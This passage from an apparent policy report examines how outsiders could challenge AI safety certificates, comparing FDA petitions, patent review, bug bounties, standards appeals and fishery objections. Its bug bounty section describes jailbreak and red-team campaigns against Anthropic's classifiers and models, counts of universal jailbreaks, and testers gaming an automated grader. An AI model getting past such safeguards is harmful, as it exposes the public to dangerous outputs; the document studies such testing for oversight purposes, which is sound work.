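In September 2019 the FDA published guidance on how it would recognise petitions filed mainly for delay. It said it would name these petitions in its reports to Congress and refer them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* describes one referral. The FDA received the petition on 8 November 2021 and denied it 37 days later, saying that it appeared to be for delay and raised no valid issue. The agency made no such finding in fiscal 2023.

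The number of 505(q) petitions fell sharply around this time. The FDA received 11 in fiscal 2019, 7 in 2022 and 4 in 2023, compared with the 17 to 37 a year that Carrier and Minniti counted between 2011 and 2015. The agency thinks its guidance may have contributed, but the timing only partly fits, because petitions had already dropped in fiscal 2019 and the final guidance came out in the last month of that year. The FDA said in its *Twelfth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* that the cause of the fiscal 2019 drop was unclear. Companies may have reacted to a draft the agency issued in October 2018. The guidance also explained which petitions fall under section 505(q), so part of the later decline could be a change in how the agency classifies them.

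### The case against Shire ViroPharma

The FTC tried to punish ViroPharma after the fact for allegedly filing baseless objections to keep generic versions of Vancocin, its antibiotic capsule, off the market. Between 2006 and 2012, ViroPharma made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits against the agency, according to *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff, v. Shire ViroPharma Inc., Defendant*. Of these 46 filings, 24 were citizen petitions or related documents. According to Locke Lord (2018), the complaint also alleged that a consultant had given ViroPharma a "Generic Management Plan" that suggested such petitions as a tactic.

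The FTC said that the FDA had been ready to approve a generic version of Vancocin in 2010 and that ViroPharma's filings delayed approval by two years, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FTC sues Shire ViroPharma for fighting generic entry of Vancocin*. In April 2012 the FDA rejected the company's petition as unsupported and approved three generics. FDLI's *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2020) reports that ViroPharma lost 70% of its Vancocin sales within a few months. That loss may explain why the company would have wanted the delay.

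By the time the FTC sued in February 2017, the drug company Shire had bought ViroPharma and sold Vancocin. The FTC sued under a law that applies to a company that "is violating" or "is about to violate" the rules. A federal court dismissed the case because the petitions were long past, and an appeals court agreed in February 2019, according to Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc* (2019). Neither court decided whether the filings had been illegal. Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission's Wings* notes that the lower court rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to petition the government protected it. The FTC could therefore still use competition law against petitions if it sued earlier.

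A penalty for abusive challenges to AI certificates would need to cover past conduct explicitly, because a company could file a challenge, delay a competitor's launch by two months and withdraw the challenge long before any authority had prepared a case.

### Petitions about drugs already on sale

The FDA has complained for years that the deadline for 505(q) petitions makes it deal with petitions against pending generics before others that may matter more to public health, including those about dangerous drugs. The agency says it has generally met the deadline, but partly by taking staff away from other work, including other citizen petitions. A doctor with evidence about a harmful drug may therefore wait years for an answer, while a brand-name company with a weak argument about a competitor gets one within five months.

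The FDA's complaint is less convincing than it used to be. The agency repeated it in its report for fiscal 2023, when it received only four 505(q) petitions. The FDA was also slow to answer safety petitions before the 505(q) deadline existed, and it has no binding deadline for a final answer to them. But the FDA is right in principle. If a certifier sets a fixed deadline for only some challenges, it should choose those challenges by the possible harm rather than by the type of challenger or the stage of the application.

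Chen, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety*, studied petitions from individuals, nonprofits, public officials and other non-manufacturers, who filed 346 of the 1,915 petitions submitted from 2001 to 2013. By March 2016 the FDA had granted or denied 204 of the 346. It granted 5 in full and a substantive part of another 18, a success rate of 11%. (The paper gives 12.7%, apparently because it divided the 23 successes by the 181 failures.) The average decision took 2.85 years, and 127 petitions were still pending, some after more than a decade.

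Some of the 23 successes did not challenge an approved product, such as the four about health claims for foods or vitamins. Of the 130 petitions about drugs in the whole sample, 15 were successful requests for the FDA to relabel, restrict or withdraw drugs already on sale. The table gives six examples from the paper's list, counting three petitions about tramadol as one.

| Drug | Request | Filed | Time to decision | Result |
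|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox-2 inhibitors (painkillers) | Withdraw some of them | January 2005 | 6 months | Granted in part |
| Gadolinium (used in medical scans) | Act on the risk of a serious disease | April 2010 | 9 months | Granted in part |
| Sibutramine (for weight loss) | Ban it | December 2009 | 13 months | Granted |
| Fluoroquinolones (antibiotics) | Various safety measures | August 2006 | 23 months | Granted in part |
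| GP IIb/IIIa inhibitors (for blood clots) | Change the label | March 2005 | 8 years | Granted in part |
| Tramadol (painkiller) | Change the label and tighten legal controls | October 2005 | 10 years | Granted in part |

The consumer group Public Citizen filed four of the 23 successful petitions. One was the sibutramine petition, which relied on early results from a large trial and on reports of side effects. It was the only petition that the FDA granted in full and that led to major action against a prescription drug. Almost all the partial successes produced new labels, warnings or other advice about risk. If the FDA is typical, outsiders who challenge an AI certificate would more often get its wording narrowed than have it withdrawn.

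These petitions are a better model for AI than patent review in one respect, because new evidence can make a drug approval wrong even if it was reasonable when granted, as apparently happened with sibutramine. But a similar procedure would be useless for AI at the FDA's usual pace, since a developer might replace a model two or three times while a petition about it was pending.

The quality of the evidence made a large difference. The attorneys general of Connecticut and Illinois won new warnings on thalidomide and fluoroquinolones after an academic drug-safety group and Public Citizen supplied them with data. Four earlier petitions from the same offices had contained no data, and the FDA denied them all. Organisations or physicians submitted 17 of the 23 successful petitions, although individuals had led 44% of all petitions in the study. Petitions are easy to file but hard to win, so a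 right that is open to everybody can in practice be effective only for a few well-equipped groups.

### What a high denial rate means

A high denial rate is a poor measure of bad faith, so the 92% rate does not prove that companies abuse the system. People with no competing product were denied nearly as often. The FDA rejected 89% of the decided petitions in Chen and colleagues' sample, and few patients who complain about side effects are trying to delay a generic.

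The timing and repetition of petitions are better evidence of an improper motive. Carrier and Minniti report that Bayer petitioned against a generic version of its contraceptive device Mirena one day before the patent expired, and that Teva filed eight petitions to protect Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug. They also found that the FDA granted only 2% of petitions filed within six months of the end of a patent or other exclusive right. A late petition can have an innocent explanation, since a company may not study a generic closely until it is about to face one, but that explanation is weaker for an eighth petition than for a first.

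There is also some evidence that the FDA is defensive. When someone petitions about a drug already on sale, the FDA judges a challenge to its own decision. Chen and colleagues sorted 157 denials that rested at least partly on scientific grounds. In 65, the petitioner had not supplied enough data, and some of these petitions were plainly hopeless, such as one that relied on statements from an unnamed speaker. In another 69, the petitioner had supplied evidence but the FDA interpreted it differently. The agency usually answered in detail and may have been right every time, but no independent body checked. In eight more cases, it accepted the petitioner's analysis but still refused to act because it thought the drug's benefits or the cost of the remedy outweighed the danger.

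The FDA can also be slow when outsiders have a strong case. In 2014 it received two petitions asking for further warnings on fluoroquinolones. In November 2015 its advisory panel voted overwhelmingly for label changes, but the agency had not answered either petition when Chen and colleagues published their study in May 2016.

Patent challengers do far better than FDA petitioners, winning on at least one claim in 80% of final decisions. They pay more to file, the patent office filters out many petitions first, and the judges are not the people who granted the patent. They also gain less from a hopeless case, because the patent stays in force until they win. A brand-name drug company can profit from a losing petition if the FDA takes time to answer it. An AI developer could profit in the same way if filing a challenge were enough to hold up a competitor's certificate.

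## What can bug bounties and outside flaw reports prove about a certified model?

Companies that object to a drug or a patent take their evidence to a government agency, but people who find a flaw in an AI model usually report it to the developer, often through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws under set rules. Bounties can produce the evidence a challenger would need. Developers also cite them when nobody finds a serious flaw, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5, but failing to find a flaw proves much less about a model than finding one.

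### How a bounty works

Every bounty has a scope, the list of flaws that the company will pay for. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March whose scope includes hijacked AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological risks. Google also left jailbreaks out of the AI bounty it launched in October 2025. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* does pay for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

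The rules of engagement determine who may test and how. Anthropic takes applications for its biological programme through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. Anthropic gives accepted testers a set of harmful questions and free access to a copy of its latest model with the safeguards on, which they may use only for authorised testing. Testers who get past the safeguards send in their method, and the company tries to reproduce the result. OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks someone's agent to work at least half the time. Companies then judge how serious the flaw is and decide what to pay. Anthropic offers up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

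Anthropic's testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed the problem.

A bounty therefore differs from a challenge in most ways that matter to a certifier. The developer decides what counts as a flaw, judges the report by what Anthropic calls its "sole criteria and discretion", and controls publication. No certificate depends on the result. A tester who breaks model M could collect a reward, and the developer could fix the flaw, without the certifier ever learning that its certificate was wrong. The non-disclosure agreement could stop the tester from telling the certifier. Certifiers could prevent this by certifying a model only if the developer lets bounty participants report to the certifier too.

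### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty on a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The prototype protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 per report for detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes, but no report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell.

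In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public test in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline case. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

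The public and private tests could have had different results by luck. If people found universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 3,700 hours in both tests, the private bounty would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none. The public test was also easier in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas the invited testers usually got one retry. The results alone therefore don't show that the public found a weakness the invited testers had missed, or that the public system was weaker.

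*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four further rounds. The table also includes the two bounties that the security company Gray Swan ran before Fable 5's release, as described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

| Test | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, private bounty | About 4,720 hours | None |
| Public test, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One, plus a borderline case |
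| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 queries | Four |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 queries | One |
| Cheap classifier backed by a stronger one | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty |
| Production version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | None |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's, public bounty | 100,000 attempts, about 1,000 hours | None |
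| Fable 5, private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |

Participants in the public bounty before Fable 5's release found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. Anthropic lists several reasons for caution about these results. Participants could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifiers blocked them. The public bounty tested a different model, Opus 4.8, with similar but not identical safeguards. Few people attacked Fable 5 itself, because the private bounty was short and had strict entry requirements. The "thousands of hours" of testing that Anthropic reported for Fable's safeguards probably include the hours spent on Opus 4.8.

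Bounties also allow comparisons between two systems, but only rough ones, because serious finds are so rare. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight target questions. Testers found 13 in the oldest system in the study (0.019 per thousand queries) and one in the production version (0.005 per thousand). The difference could be due to chance. If the production version had been no better than the oldest system, the expected number of finds would have been about 3.7, and testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty's questions and payments also changed between rounds.

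### What a failed search supports

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. A search that finds nothing in *T* hours therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*T* on the rate. For 1,000 hours, the bound is one jailbreak every 333 hours. At that rate, ten people working full time would find one in less than a week on average.

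The total effort after release can also be much larger than in any bounty. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If it had 100 million users and one in 100,000 spent an hour a day trying to break it, their attempts would total 1,000 hours a day, as much as the entire bounty. A rate near the upper bound would mean about three universal jailbreaks a day. The true rate might be far lower, but the bounty alone couldn't show that.

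Even this bound is too optimistic, because it treats every hour of testing as equally likely to succeed. Suppose beginners with no realistic chance of success put in 950 of the 1,000 hours and experts put in the other 50. The result then shows only that experts find fewer than 3 jailbreaks per 50 hours, or one about every 17 hours at most. A certifier who reports the total hours without saying who did the testing could make the test look stronger than it was.

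Anthropic's results show how much a tester's skill matters. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the fifth system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Before Fable 5's release, AISI made quick progress towards a universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had also asked to test the safeguards before the release, spent five days adapting an earlier attack and got Opus 4.8, with protection near-identical to Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models (2026)* used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of them, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies caused most of the remaining failures. Many hours of fixed attacks would therefore provide little evidence of how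 well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

The time each tester spends also matters, not just the total. Active testers in the first bounty averaged about 26 hours each, and participants in the public test about 11. But the four universal jailbreaks in Cunningham and colleagues' oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates, and the one in the next system took 100. A thousand people who each give up after an hour add 1,000 hours to the total but are very unlikely to find an attack that takes several days to develop.

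Criminals and governments may also have stronger motives than bounty hunters. Anthropic's payouts averaged about $20 per hour of testing in the private bounty and $15 in the public test, and most participants earned nothing. Its advertised maximum has since risen from $15,000 in an early programme to $25,000 and then $35,000. A criminal group that expected to earn millions from a jailbreak would have reason to work on it for much longer, and it would not report what it found. Sharma and colleagues also point out that testers received their reward once the model gave half as much detail as an unprotected one, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful jailbreak.

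A search for flaws can quickly reveal a very weak safeguard, and a search that finds nothing suggests that a casual user is less likely to break the model. A certifier who relies on a failed search should report the testers' skill, tools, pay and hours, and state which version of the model they attacked.

### When the developer judges the report

The developer also decides whether a successful attack counts. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well have been right, but no neutral body was responsible for checking its account.

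Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, describes a harder case. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the model and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that none was a real jailbreak. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, Anthropic decided that each request was acceptable on its own. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects, but has not shown by experiment, that weaker models could achieve about as much by themselves. A neutral judge could have asked for that experiment.

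Anthropic's policy on what its classifiers should block changes over time. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so part of what Amazon reported as a jailbreak in June was permitted use by September. Anthropic also changed the wording of its safety claim. In June, it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5. In September, it said that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak in Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as universal and easy to discover and use, so a universal jailbreak known only to a few experts might not contradict the September claim. A challenge procedure would need to hold the developer to the wording and policy in force when the certifier issued the certificate.

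A certifier may also need to define failure more broadly than a researcher does. One report in the first private bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count the report, because the classifier itself had worked. That was reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a product's certificate covers the whole system, so the same error would have made the certificate wrong.

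### Legal protection and flaw disclosure

A researcher who tests a model outside a bounty can look like an attacker. Anthropic's 2025 blog post suggests that a developer could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and investigate them. That would be sensible against criminals, but it would also catch independent testers. A developer can close a tester's account or sue for breach of its terms. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy does not stop private lawsuits, and it is unclear whether the policy covers someone testing for dangerous answers rather than security flaws.

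Developers can offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow certain rules. Brundage and colleagues want developers and policymakers to protect good-faith testing and auditing if auditors follow established best practices, but to leave careless auditors liable. For challenges to certificates, the protection should also cover giving the evidence to the certifier. Otherwise a researcher could lawfully find a flaw but risk a lawsuit for reporting it.

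Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would use standard flaw reports and follow common rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a wide scope and a legal safe harbour. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected, since a jailbreak for one company's model often works on others.

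Developers have since adopted parts of the proposal, though not necessarily because of it. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts some safety problems that are not conventional security vulnerabilities, but it excludes most jailbreaks. Researchers can send some jailbreaks to Anthropic's cyber programme and use the industry's new severity scales to describe them in a common way. Legal protection is harder to assess. In May 2026 Anthropic closed an older disclosure programme and directed researchers to its public bounty (Anthropic, 2026). HackerOne's record shows that the old programme had the platform's general safe harbour, but the entry for the platform's AI safe harbour is blank. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, which would help officials but is much narrower than a centre that warns every affected developer.

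### Floods of reports

AI-written reports that take little effort to produce can overwhelm the people who have to read them. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. He ended its paid bug bounty in January 2026 to remove the financial incentive to submit poorly researched reports, many of them written with AI. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, he wrote that fewer than one report in 20 had been genuine since the start of 2025.

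A certifier could filter out many worthless reports by requiring each challenger to submit an attack that a computer can rerun. Automatic grading worked fairly well in Anthropic's public test, where regrading with better tools would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes. But Sharma and colleagues found that their highest-scoring testers had mostly exploited the grading system, and that many of the answers those testers obtained were much less useful than the scores suggested. A person should therefore check any result that would change a certificate.

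Filtering reports does not help if AI systems find genuine flaws faster than people can repair them. But a certifier has less to do than a software maintainer because it doesn't have to repair the flaws. If 50 researchers report attacks that all defeat the same safeguard, the certifier can make one decision about whether the certificate is still correct.

### What a reproducible flaw proves

Whether a working attack refutes a certificate depends on what the certificate claims. If model M's certificate states that no prompt can make version 3 write working ransomware, one transcript that the certifier can reproduce refutes that claim. The attack doesn't have to work every time. If it succeeds on one attempt in ten, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's 50% rule may be reasonable for deciding which reports to reward, but it would be too strict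 as a test of such a certificate.

A jailbreak transcript rarely disproves a claim that risk is below a threshold. Suppose the certifier estimated that 1,000 people a year would try to misuse model M, that one in 1,000 would get past its safeguards, and that one in 1,000 of those would then cause a major attack they couldn't have caused without it. The expected number of such attacks is 0.001 a year. If the certificate's limit is 0.01, a new jailbreak that lets one person in 200 past the safeguards raises the expected number to 0.005, which is still within the limit, while one that lets one in ten past raises it to 0.1, which is over the limit. The transcript proves that the jailbreak exists, but the certifier also needs to know how many people could find and use it, how much more it would let them do than they could with weaker models, and how quickly the developer could block it.

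Certifiers could instead certify how much effort it takes to break a model, which is easier to test than the overall risk and more realistic than a promise that no attack will ever work. Anthropic came close to this in its Fable 5 system card, where it expected its cyber classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". A challenger could refute such a claim with dated logs of a successful attack by a small team. But the wording would have to be more precise than Anthropic's. AISI's jailbreak worked on single questions and some multi-step attacks within days but could not reliably complete long attacks by release, so whether the classifiers held up depends on which of these counts as breaking them.

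## How do certifiers and standards bodies handle appeals and objections?

Researchers who disagree with a developer about whether an attack counts can take their evidence to the developer's certifier. Certifiers have handled complaints for decades, in fields from food to information security. The procedure depends on whether an outsider thinks that the standard itself is too weak, that a certifier applied it wrongly in one case, or that the certifier is not competent to apply it at all.

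Suppose a certifier tested a model with 20 capture-the-flag exercises, and a researcher thinks they are all too easy. If the standard lists the exercises, the certifier did nothing wrong by using them, and the researcher has to persuade the standards body to change the list. If the standard lets certifiers choose their own exercises, the researcher can dispute the certificate. If the certifier has made the same poor choice for ten other models, the researcher could also complain to its accreditation body, the organisation that checks whether certifiers are competent.

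### Disputes about a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of the standards that certifiers use, including those for AI management. Only their members, which are national standards bodies, can appeal. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the organisations' shared rulebook, a national body can appeal against a committee's decision to the level above it, and eventually to the governing board. It can argue that the committee broke the rules, or that the decision harms trade, safety, health or the environment. But an appeal about a draft standard goes ahead only if it raises a question of principle or the draft could damage ISO's or IEC's reputation, so a technical mistake alone is not enough.

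These appeals are hard to win. In 2008 the national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of Office Open XML, a Microsoft document format. The technical boards of ISO and IEC declined to take the appeals further, and the standard was published.

A researcher would therefore need the support of a national body. In the United States, people affected by the work of the national IEC committees that shape this body's position can complain within 30 days, but only about a "substantive procedural action or inaction", according to AAMI's *UNSC/IEC TAGs*.

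The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the organisations that write American standards, lets more people appeal. Anyone with a direct and material interest can comment on a draft, and the standards developer must answer objections in writing. According to ANSI's *Appeals 2023* (2023), interested parties can then appeal to the developer if its handling of the standard has harmed or will harm them. After that, they can appeal to ANSI's Board of Standards Review and finally to its Appeals Board, which has nine to 18 members drawn from ANSI's membership (ANSI's *Appeals Board*). Some developers also protect appellants while an appeal is pending. For example, AAMI, which writes standards for medical devices, suspends the contested action until it has resolved or considered the appeal.

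ANSI considers only whether a technical objection received due process, though the standards developer may choose to hear technical appeals itself. If the researcher appealed about the 20 exercises, ANSI would ask whether the committee had properly considered the objection and replied to it, not whether the exercises were too easy. A committee made up mostly of AI developers could therefore answer every objection and still keep the easy exercises. This division of labour is sensible for an institute that oversees standards in hundreds of fields, provided the committee includes people with a reason to want a hard test.

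The EU has a procedure for challenging the substance of harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, but only member states and the European Parliament can use it. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Under Article 11 of the EU's regulation on standards, reproduced in *Formal objections to harmonised standards*, a member state or the Parliament can object that a standard "does not entirely satisfy" those requirements. The Commission consults a committee or other experts, then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

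Companies, researchers and consumer groups cannot file a formal objection themselves and would have to convince a government or the Parliament to file one. The Commission would also review its own decision to cite the standard, just as the FDA reviews its own approvals when it receives petitions about drugs already on sale.

### The standards for the EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's standards are not yet finished. The first, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must have. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write these standards, announced the standard's publication in July (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). The risk management standard, which matters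 more for safety claims, was still a draft when the two bodies sent it to their members for comment in May (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for amending the Act.

The attempt to catch up caused a dispute. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that comments from the consultation would then go into the next version. Someone who pointed out a weak test could therefore see the standard published with the weakness still in it. The leaders of several of the AI projects sent a letter of protest, not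 a formal appeal, asking the two bodies to bring back the consensus process and arguing that the new approach broke the bodies' internal rules (MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). Neither the Parliament nor any member state appears to have formally objected to EN 18286 since its citation.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted the European Commission to publish the affiliations and meeting minutes of the experts who write the standards. The Commission replied that it did not hold the affiliations and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On 25 November 2026, 16 months after the complaint, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the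 process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

This secrecy makes a formal objection harder to prepare. A government has to explain to the Commission in detail what is wrong with a standard, and it would help to know whether the committee had considered and rejected a stricter test, and why. But the Commission checks draft standards before citing them, using a checklist that covers whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If a standard passes both checks, it would also be easier to show later that a certifier had applied it wrongly.

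### A complaint about an AI management certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to assess AI risks and correct problems. Anthropic obtained certification under it in January 2025. Certification does not mean that any particular model is safe. It also doesn't help much with the AI Act, because the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for meeting the Act's rules on quality management. The Commission found that the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and that their management systems have different purposes.

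Certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for those who certify against ISO/IEC 42001, such as how much their auditors must know about AI. It relies on 17021-1 for handling complaints. Certifiers of products, processes and services follow ISO/IEC 17065, which would be the more natural basis for certifying model M itself.

The two standards have similar rules on complaints and appeals. The certifier must have a documented process, gather the information it needs, leave the decision to people who were not involved in the disputed work, and tell the complainant the outcome whenever possible. ISO/IEC 17065 also bars staff who have worked for or advised the client in the previous two years from deciding. Neither standard sets a deadline or requires a judge from outside the certifier. Certifiers publish their own versions of the process.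 For example, Control Union (UK), which certifies fisheries, offers its *CU UK MSC & ASC Appeals & Complaints Procedure* (2024) as a free download.

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak in model M to its developer, which holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Three months later, the developer has neither assessed the report nor fixed the flaw, so the researcher complains to the certifier. The developer's inaction might show that the certificate was wrong, because a working management system should have dealt with the report. The jailbreak alone would not be enough evidence, since certification does not guarantee that a model cannot be jailbroken.

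| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The certifier checks whether the complaint concerns a certificate it issued | The certifier |
| Investigation | It asks the developer for an explanation and records, and may audit it at short notice | The certifier |
| Decision | It judges whether the management system has failed and what the developer must do | Certifier staff who did not work on the original audit |
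| Notice | It tells the researcher the outcome, and discusses with both sides whether to publish it | The certifier |
| Complaint about the certifier | Someone checks whether the certifier followed ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The accreditation body |
| Complaint about the accreditation body | Someone checks whether it supervised the certifier properly | The accreditation body, then an international association of such bodies |

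The certifier judges its own work in the first four stages. Using staff who did not carry out the audit helps, because they have no mistake of their own to hide. But they still work for the certifier, which the developer pays, and withdrawing the certificate could mean admitting that the certifier should never have issued it. The researcher may also find the answer hard to dispute, because the certifier must keep the developer's records confidential.

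Accreditation bodies are more independent. They assess certifiers regularly, observe some of their audits and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation. But they normally expect a complainant to go to the certifier first, and they supervise certifiers' work but don't make certification decisions. An accreditation body could agree that the certifier had investigated the jailbreak report badly, then send the complaint back to the same certifier. Accreditation is also often voluntary. If model M's developer had chosen an unaccredited certifier, the researcher would have nobody to complain to after the fourth stage.

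### Objections to fishery certificates

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) is a nonprofit that sets a standard for sustainable fishing and licenses a label for seafood that meets it. Independent certifiers assess each fishery. Unlike the ISO/IEC standards, the MSC's rules let outsiders object to a certifier's decision and have someone other than the certifier judge the objection.

The Marine Stewardship Council accepts objections from the fishery itself, from anyone who gave written feedback on the draft assessment or attended a meeting about it, and from anyone the certifier wrongly prevented from taking part. Objectors do not have to show that they were harmed. A similar rule for AI would let people object before anyone was harmed, but it would exclude a researcher who first heard of a model when the developer released it.

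Each point in an objection must rest on information that the certifier received during the assessment, concern how the certifier carried out the assessment (including its reasons for each score), and be able to change the outcome. The objector has 15 working days to file after the certifier publishes its final draft report.

Objections therefore come before the certificate is final. This is an advantage because no customer is relying on the certificate yet and the certifier can correct a draft without withdrawing anything. However, the procedure is not a challenge after approval in the sense used here. Someone who finds new evidence a year later can only complain to the certifier or raise the matter with Assurance Services International (ASI), the organisation that oversees the MSC's certifiers. For an AI model, a right to object only before certification would cover unsound tests but not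 new jailbreaks or changes in how people use the model.

In February 2025 the MSC introduced a pilot process that changed who assesses objections. Previously, an independent adjudicator, a legal expert in dispute resolution, judged whether an objection had a reasonable chance of success (MSC, *At least one Notice of Objection has been received*, 2024) and then presided over the dispute. Under the pilot, the adjudicator initially decides only whether the objector is eligible, and ASI appraises the objection. ASI can investigate it and require the certifier to respond to any errors it finds, or refer it to the adjudicator. If ASI refers it, the two sides try to reach an agreement. If they fail, the adjudicator holds a hearing and then upholds the objection, dismisses it or sends the report back to the certifier.

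ASI probably understands fishery assessments better than a lawyer does. But a serious error by a certifier can reflect badly on ASI's supervision, so ASI has a conflict of interest that the adjudicator does not.

Objecting has become cheaper over time. The MSC at one point cut the maximum cost from £15,000 to £5,000, according to SeafoodSource's *MSC reduces cost cap on objections*. Objectors now pay a fee only if their objection is accepted for appraisal, and they can ask for a waiver in exceptional circumstances. The fee is far less than the cost of a patent challenge, but it does not cover experts or lawyers.

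### Why few objections stop a certificate

A 2013 study by critics of the MSC counted 19 formal objections and found that only one had prevented a fishery from being certified. The MSC attacked the study's methods and pointed out that its researchers, or the organisations that employed them, had filed about a third of the objections. That involvement could have biased how they interpreted the cases, but it does not change the count. HuffPost's *Sustainable fish guidelines too lenient* (2013) reports a better argument from the MSC, that nine fisheries had received certificates after objections only by accepting 13 additional conditions. If those nine were among the 19, objections changed the result in about half of the cases.

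An objection can fail and still have an effect, as it did in the dispute over pollock from Russia's Sea of Okhotsk. The conservation group WWF and the At-Sea Processors Association, which represents American companies that fish for pollock, objected to the certifier's decision. WWF withdrew after the fishery changed its plans for collecting data. The adjudicator, Michael Lodge, agreed with the trade association that at least one of the certifier's scores "is not adequately justified", according to SeafoodSource's *MSC sends pollock decision back to Moody Marine*, and sent the assessment back. The fishery got its certificate after the certifier did more work, but *Independent adjudicator issues final decision in Russia Sea of Okhotsk pollock fishery* quotes the MSC's standards director as saying that the objection had improved the scientific basis of the decision. The MSC, which published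 that article, has an interest in presenting the process as useful, but the change in data collection was a concrete gain. The trade association, though a commercial rival, had also raised a valid point, as drug companies sometimes do at the FDA.

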